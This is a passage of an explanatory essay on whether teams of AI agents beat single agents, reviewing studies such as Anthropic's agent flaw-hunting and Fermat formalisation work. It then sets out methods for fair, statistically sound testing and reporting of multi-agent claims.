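Another experiment in the Anthropic study compared a coordinating group with independent agents. The group's 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, discussed their work on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three.

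About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, to which the independent agents had been confined. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find, and independent agents could have been given the same freedom. The two methods complemented each other, since only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The agents in the group also built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to beat uncoordinated search in future.

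*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that communication itself can help. It compares teams of agents that share a directory and have no fixed roles with the best result from an equal number of independent agents. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires solving unfamiliar problems, a team matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents, and larger teams had a greater advantage. Counting agents leaves out the tokens used to read the directory, but each team member would have to use four times as many tokens as an independent agent to cancel that lead.

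Teams of four also did better on two open-ended problems. The first was packing polyominoes (shapes made of joined squares) as tightly as possible. The team scored 0.922, while the best of four independent agents scored 0.893 and the previous record was 0.894. The second was writing the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits at a required accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the independent agents and 2,461 for the best human entry.

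Communication helps more on these tasks than on exam questions, because agents that experiment for hours make discoveries worth sharing, and the others can use the score to decide which ones to copy. Park and colleagues report that independent agents may do better when compute is limited or progress is hard to measure. Most of the debate experiments meet at least one of these conditions.

Communication can fail on long projects too. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based game. With two older models, the share of proposed changes that the group merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Newer models such as Opus 4.8 merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged often and did real work on shared files, and the games were poor in every case.

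### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Large projects completed by teams of agents are the most striking evidence for such teams, and the hardest to interpret. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, or about $10 per session.

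A larger feat followed in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and mathematicians had expected a computer-checkable version to take years. Dozens of Claude agents wrote one in the proof language Lean in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

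The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the statements still to prove and their dependencies. Anthropic says the graph helped them choose their next task and work in parallel. This comparison suggests that a team needs a good shared record. It does not compare a team with a single agent, and Anthropic's September account reports no single-agent run at equal cost.

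The agents wrote about six billion tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that these would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. The estimate excludes input tokens, which made up most of the extra cost of Vals AI's teams.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported a second run with 1,000 agents. The agents had ordinary programming tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and produced a proof a seventh as long. But they also had a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run, so the savings cannot be credited to the larger number of agents.

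Speed is the only clear reason these projects needed many agents. The first team produced six billion tokens in 11 days, or about 6,300 per second, and the second run averaged about 19,000 per second. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need almost two years to match the first team's output. It might not have to write as much, since it couldn't duplicate other agents' work, but it would have to keep track of thousands of theorems across many context windows. Whether it could finish, and at what cost, is unknown.

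## How should a multi-agent claim be tested and reported?

A sound test compares the team with simpler methods that have at least the same budget, the same tools and the same tuning. It also uses enough questions to tell a gain from noise. The procedure has seven steps.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| State the claim (accuracy, cost or speed) and the main comparison before the test | Reporting whichever result looks best afterwards |
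| Choose the budget unit that fits the claim, and record the others | Calling a baseline equal when it had half the tokens |
| Pick baselines that isolate the exchange between agents | Crediting discussion with the effect of a better prompt or more samples |
| Tune every method equally, on separate questions | Mistaking the luckiest configuration for the best one |
| Run everything more than once | Reporting a fluke |
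| Compare the methods question by question | Missing small real gains, or treating noise as a gain |
| Publish the logs | Hiding cut-off answers, scoring faults and unmeasured costs |

### Claims and budgets

A team can be more accurate at the same cost, equally accurate at a lower cost, or faster, and the claim determines which unit to use when matching methods. A claim about cost requires matching them by price, while a claim about speed requires matching them by elapsed time, with the baseline's samples run in parallel. Recording the other units as well lets readers with different constraints redo the comparison. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was on the Pareto front for accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but for accuracy and price in only one.

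The claim should also name the datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that papers on debate shared few datasets, and that some tested a new method on a dataset introduced in the same paper. Readers cannot tell from such results whether the method works generally or only on the tasks its inventors chose.

Budgets rarely match exactly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a rule for such cases. A comparison can show that a team gains only if the baseline uses at least as much of the chosen resource as the team. It can show that the team does not gain if the baseline uses no more. Suppose five agents debate for two rounds, producing 15 responses, and the baseline is a vote over their five initial answers. If the vote scores at least as high, the ten debate responses brought no gain. If the debate scores higher, that does not show a gain from debating, because ten more independent samples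 might have done as well.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 team configurations from nine studies. In 356 cases, a baseline with the same limit or a smaller budget scored at least as high as the team. In 51 cases, the team beat a baseline with an equal limit or a higher cost. The evidence was inconclusive in the remaining 109. Six of the nine studies set out to audit multi-agent claims sceptically, so these proportions don't describe the whole literature.

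### Five controls

The table lists a minimum set of controls for a three-agent, two-round debate. The last column applies when the experimenter reuses the debate's initial answers where possible.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests | Extra calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from a well-tuned prompt | Better instructions | 1 |
| Self-consistency at equal budget | More samples | 9 to 23, depending on the unit |
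| Vote over the team's initial answers | The vote, without any discussion | 0 |
| Revision without seeing peers | A second look at the question | 6 |
| One longer chain of thought | More thinking | 1 long call |

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for two rounds. Adding the controls removed most of the apparent gain from debate.

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy (%) |
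|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,172 | 40.8 |
| One answer, longer-thinking prompt | 1,120 | 46.4 |
| Vote over the initial answers | about 4,200 | 55.9 |
| Debate with text from unrelated questions | 19,144 | 55.0 |
| Debate | 19,571 | 56.7 |
| Self-consistency, 16 samples | 13,982 | 58.1 |

Debate scores almost 16 points higher than a single answer, but only 0.8 points higher than a vote over its own initial answers, and lower than self-consistency, which used fewer tokens. The differences among the last four rows are within the noise. But a researcher who ran only the methods in the first and fifth rows would have reported a large gain from debate.

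The longer-thinking control failed here because the prompt led the model to write slightly less than usual. A control needs checking as much as the method does. *Sample More, Reflect Less* describes a similar failure with Reflexion, which retries only when the model judges its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged every answer to be correct, so the method never retried and was equivalent to a single chain of thought. The paper found this by counting how often the retry step ran.

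In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) recommend a related check, which is to report results separately for the tasks where coordination could have had an effect. In their experiment, these were the tasks where agents had stored a warning from an earlier failure. In a debate, they would be the questions on which the initial answers differ. The full test result still matters, because a user pays for the debate on every question.

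One pool of samples is enough to test self-consistency at several compute budgets. *Sample More, Reflect Less* generated 16 independent answers per question. To estimate the accuracy of a six-sample vote, it drew six answers from the pool 200 times, took a vote each time, and averaged the results. The same pool also gives estimates for every vote size up to 16. The experimenter can then measure how much compute a team of agents used and look up the baseline's accuracy at that budget.

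Some claims need further controls:

- A claim for a mixed-model team needs a vote among the same models, and the best single model sampled at the same cost.
- A claim for a team with tools needs a single agent that has the same tools.
- A claim that agents pool different information needs a single agent that has all of it.

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) show why equal tools matter in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. They built 588 questions about stock trades and designed a team of agents by hand to answer them. With GPT-5, the team scored 96.5%, while a vote over five single-agent answers scored 57.0%. The team's system also included ordinary Python code that divided up the work and made the final comparison between investors. The experiment shows that the whole system works well, but a single agent with the same code might have closed much of the gap.

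A further experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each of five agents only part of the evidence about four candidates. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote among agents that saw the same partial evidence scored 7.7%. The planned test, which compared debate with a curve fitted to the voting results, showed a significant gain (p = 0.007). But random guessing would score 25%, debate with unrelated messages scored 24.8%, and a single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. The gain therefore did not justify using the team. A results table should include the score from guessing and, where possible, the score of one fully informed agent.

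### When answers cannot be put to a vote

Multi-agent teams that write reports or software usually use a judge, a set of tests or a lead agent to choose what to deliver. The simplest fair baseline is best-of-n from a single agent, using the team's own selection method. If the team can run tests while it works, the single agent should be able to as well.

The judge that selects an answer should not also give it the final score. With more attempts to choose from, a judge is more likely to find one that it rates too highly. If it also gives the final score, that mistake will be counted as quality. A different judge, or human raters who don't know which method produced which answer, can give the final score.

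A multi-agent system that merges drafts should be compared with a baseline that also merges drafts. In this baseline, one agent writes n separate drafts, and one more call reads them all and writes the final version. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes this as the smallest system in which one call reads another's independent work, and recommends comparing longer discussions with it at equal total tokens. A debate that beats this baseline shows that several exchanges work better than a single merge.

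A selector can also work without a model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's software can pick the draft most similar to the others, using a fixed measure such as shared words or, for programs, code structure. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it favours a typical draft over an unusually good one, so it suits tasks where most attempts are sound and a few go wrong.

### The best of twenty configurations

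A researcher who tries many configurations on the test questions and reports the best one will usually find a gain even if none exists. Suppose the baseline and every configuration of a team have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 200 questions. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The table gives the average lead of the best configuration over the baseline.

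| Configurations tried | Lead if scores are independent (points) | Lead if scores have correlation 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

The second column of leads is more realistic because all the configurations answer the same questions. Even then, when no configuration is really better, trying 20 of them produces an apparent gain of about four points, which is as large as many published gains.

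Researchers should choose a team's configuration on one set of questions and test it on another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated experiments in which no team design was better than the baseline. Picking the best of 20 designs without correcting for the search produced a false gain in 24.6% of the experiments. Scoring the chosen design on separate questions lowered the rate to 2.0%.

Researchers should test the same number of configurations for every method. Wunderlich and colleagues tested 15 mixtures but only four versions of self-consistency. Even self-consistency has a prompt, a temperature and a thinking effort to tune.

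Selecting the best result can also favour the baseline. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Jwalapuram and colleagues report the highest of several entries for their single-agent baselines. If six entries differ only by random variation, the highest will on average be 1.27 standard deviations above their mean. This choice may therefore account for part of the multi-agent teams' reported deficit.

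Searching for a good team of agents also uses compute. Jwalapuram and colleagues included the search in their cost figures and found that automatically designed teams cost up to ten times as much as a five-sample vote. Papers should report the search cost separately, because the amount it adds per question depends on how many questions the team answers. It adds little for a company that answers millions of questions, but much more for someone with a few hundred.

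### How many questions?

The number of questions needed depends on how large a gain the test should detect and how often the two methods differ. Let δ be the gain, and d the share of questions on which exactly one method is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, a paired test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. If the methods differ on 10% of questions and the true gain is 2 points, then n = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02², or 1,960.

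| True gain | Methods differ on 10% | Methods differ on 20% | Methods differ on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,680 | 23,520 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |

These rates of disagreement are realistic. Debate and revision without peers differed on 9% of Bertalanič and Fortuna's runs with Qwen on GSM-Hard, and debate and voting differed on 28% of Hu and colleagues' MuSiQue questions with Llama. With 100 questions, the size of many debate experiments, a test can reliably detect only gains of at least about 9 points at 10% disagreement, or 12.5 points at 20%. Even the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions is too small to reliably detect a 2-point gain.

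Here is a paired test on invented results for 2,000 questions.

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Team right | 1,500 | 125 |
| Team wrong | 85 | 290 |

The team scores 81.3% and the baseline 79.3%. Of the 210 questions that only one method answers correctly, the team gets 125 and the baseline 85, a net lead of 40. If the methods were equally good, this lead would have a standard error of √210, or about 14.5. The observed lead is 2.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.006). The gain is 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4.

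Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 points and a p-value of about 0.11, so the same results would look inconclusive. The paired test is more sensitive because both methods answer the same easy and hard questions.

A low p-value from a single run does not rule out luck. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared two ways for agents to share warnings, and a baseline with no sharing, on 100 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, using Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero. Agents had no warnings to share on the first attempt at each task, so coordination could not have affected those results. One sharing method still beat the other by 18 points, with p = 0.012 after correction for three comparisons. On a second run with the same tasks, that method trailed by 3 points.

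Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also compared ten published gains with the noise in their own experiment. Seven of the gains were smaller than 12 points, the upper limit of that noise. They present this only as an illustration, because the papers used other models, tasks and sample sizes. A larger test would have less noise. It is more useful to run a method against an identical copy of itself. If the copies differ by five points, a five-point gain over another method is weak evidence of an improvement.

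Repeated runs do not add questions, so the experimenter should average the runs for each question first, then calculate the uncertainty across questions.

Testing many methods or datasets also produces false gains. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. To account for this, Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Sample More, Reflect Less* made 36 comparisons between seven methods and repeated sampling. In ten of them, the method did significantly worse after correction within each setting, but only two of those results remained significant after correction across all 36. A claim that a team beats every listed baseline needs no correction, because each extra baseline makes the claim harder to establish.

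### Existing standards

Several guides already ask for most of this. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that agent evaluations must control for cost. It ran each agent five times on the HumanEval programming problems and reported 95% intervals for both accuracy and cost. One of its simple baselines solved 93.2% of the 164 problems for $2.45 in total. According to *ParEvalLayer* (2026), *AI Agents That Matter* also asks evaluators to consider overfitting, reproducibility and practical usefulness.

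*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* applies the advice about cost by recording accuracy and cost for each agent run. The most expensive run was on the Pareto front for accuracy and cost in only one of nine benchmarks, and on average less than a third of the models were on it. Ranking models by accuracy alone would hide how often extra spending did not improve accuracy.

Other standards cover different parts of the problem. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a model evaluation as an experiment that needs error bars and significance tests, and *Sample More, Reflect Less* follows that advice. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers the benchmarks themselves. According to Kim and colleagues, it addresses flaws that can distort performance estimates by 100% in relative terms. The ML Reproducibility Checklist, which machine-learning conferences have used,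 covers random seeds, settings and hardware. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, point out that its questions mainly concern training, so it only partly covers an agent run.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reporting card is the closest fit for multi-agent claims. Researchers use it to report the type of baseline, six kinds of resource use, a full token count, the ratio between the two budgets, the gain with its interval, the experimental conditions and the resources used to search for the design. They must enter "unknown" instead of zero for anything they did not measure.

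Actual reporting falls well short of these standards. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older non-agent benchmarks. They scored each paper on how fully it described the benchmark, the software around the model, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1 and the others 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported inference cost in any form. Only one person did the scoring, and the results are only indirect evidence about multi-agent research because the papers did not claim that teams beat single agents.

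There is more direct evidence, but no reliable count. Jwalapuram and colleagues write that comparisons between teams and single agents rarely control for calls, total cost, retries or the number of samples. Zhang and colleagues found that new debate methods were often compared only with a direct answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's nine studies, a team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a sampled baseline. In 53 of them, the team did not beat that baseline. Only 15 of those 53 leads over a single answer were statistically significant, so significance testing would have caught many of them without a new baseline.

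Readers can find faults in published logs that no summary table would show. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment, the scoring program could not find an answer in 16.0% of the single responses and 4.1% of the debate responses. It scored these as wrong, so part of debate's 16-point lead over one answer probably came from formatting. A useful log includes the prompts, every response, the token counts, the result for each question and the number of cut-off or unreadable answers. It also needs the date and exact model version, because providers sometimes change which model a name refers to.

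### Is strict matching too demanding?

A researcher might object that all these controls cost too much. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard prices, running the three-agent debate on 2,000 questions would cost about $317, assuming 100-token questions and 300-token answers. The controls would add about $1,089, more than three times the cost of the debate: $589 for a pool of 23 samples per question, $182 for revision without peers and $318 for a long chain of thought.

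Much of that computation is avoidable. Voting over the initial answers requires no extra model calls and, in the debates where voting did best, would have been enough to rule out a gain. Other researchers can reuse a published pool of samples for every new method they test on the same model and questions. A researcher who still cannot run the full set of comparisons can report a pilot study and claim only that the team beat a single answer for unknown reasons.

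Matched comparisons are more expensive for large agent teams. At $122 per application, Vals AI's most expensive team would cost $6,100 for one run over the 50 applications, and giving the single agent an equal budget would double that. For such teams, it makes sense to run the matched comparison on a sample of tasks and describe the large project as a demonstration of what the team can do.

Another objection is that matching penalises new methods. Researchers have refined single-agent prompts for years, and a new way of organising agents may start with poor settings. It may also do well only at a budget that the experiment didn't include. Researchers can address both concerns by tuning the methods equally and reporting results at several budgets. Matching by tokens would still hide a speed advantage, but a researcher who claims one can match by time instead. A new method can also be worth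 publishing before it beats the baseline, as long as the paper doesn't claim that it already has.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns against the opposite misuse, dismissing a system merely because its resource log is incomplete. Missing data leaves a claim unproven, but it does not show that the multi-agent team has no advantage.

### A model result

The table below shows invented results for the three-agent debate on 2,000 questions, with the same prices and answer lengths. The last column gives debate's lead over each baseline. A 12-sample vote would cost slightly less than the debate, so the price-matched baseline uses 13 samples.

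| Method | Responses | Total tokens | Cost (cents) | Calls in sequence | Accuracy (%) | Debate's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, tuned prompt | 1 | 400 | 1.3 | 1 | 74.0 | 7.3 (5.6 to 8.9) |
| Vote over initial answers | 3 | 1,200 | 3.8 | 1 | 78.0 | 3.3 (1.8 to 4.7) |
| Revision without peers | 9 | 5,400 | 13.0 | 3 | 79.0 | 2.3 (0.8 to 3.7) |
| One long chain of thought | 1 | 4,050 | 15.9 | 1 | 78.5 | 2.8 (1.2 to 4.3) |
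| Vote, matched by price | 13 | 5,200 | 16.6 | 1 | 79.3 | 2.0 (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Vote, matched by total tokens | 23 | 9,200 | 29.4 | 1 | 79.5 | 1.8 (0.3 to 3.2) |
| Debate | 9 | 9,000 | 15.8 | 3 | 81.3 | |

A claim based on these results could read:

> On 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions held out from tuning, three copies of Model X that debated for two rounds answered 81.3% correctly. A vote over 13 independent samples cost 5% more and answered 79.3% correctly. The difference is 2.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4; paired test, p = 0.006), and two repeat runs gave differences of 1.6 and 2.3. Debate also beat a larger vote matched by total tokens, one long chain of thought at the same price, and revision without peers using the same number of calls. Each method's configuration was chosen from 12 options using the same 500 separate questions. The claim is about accuracy and cost, not speed,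 because debate needs three calls in sequence and a vote needs only one. It covers one model and one type of question. The prompts, responses, token counts and results for every question are public.
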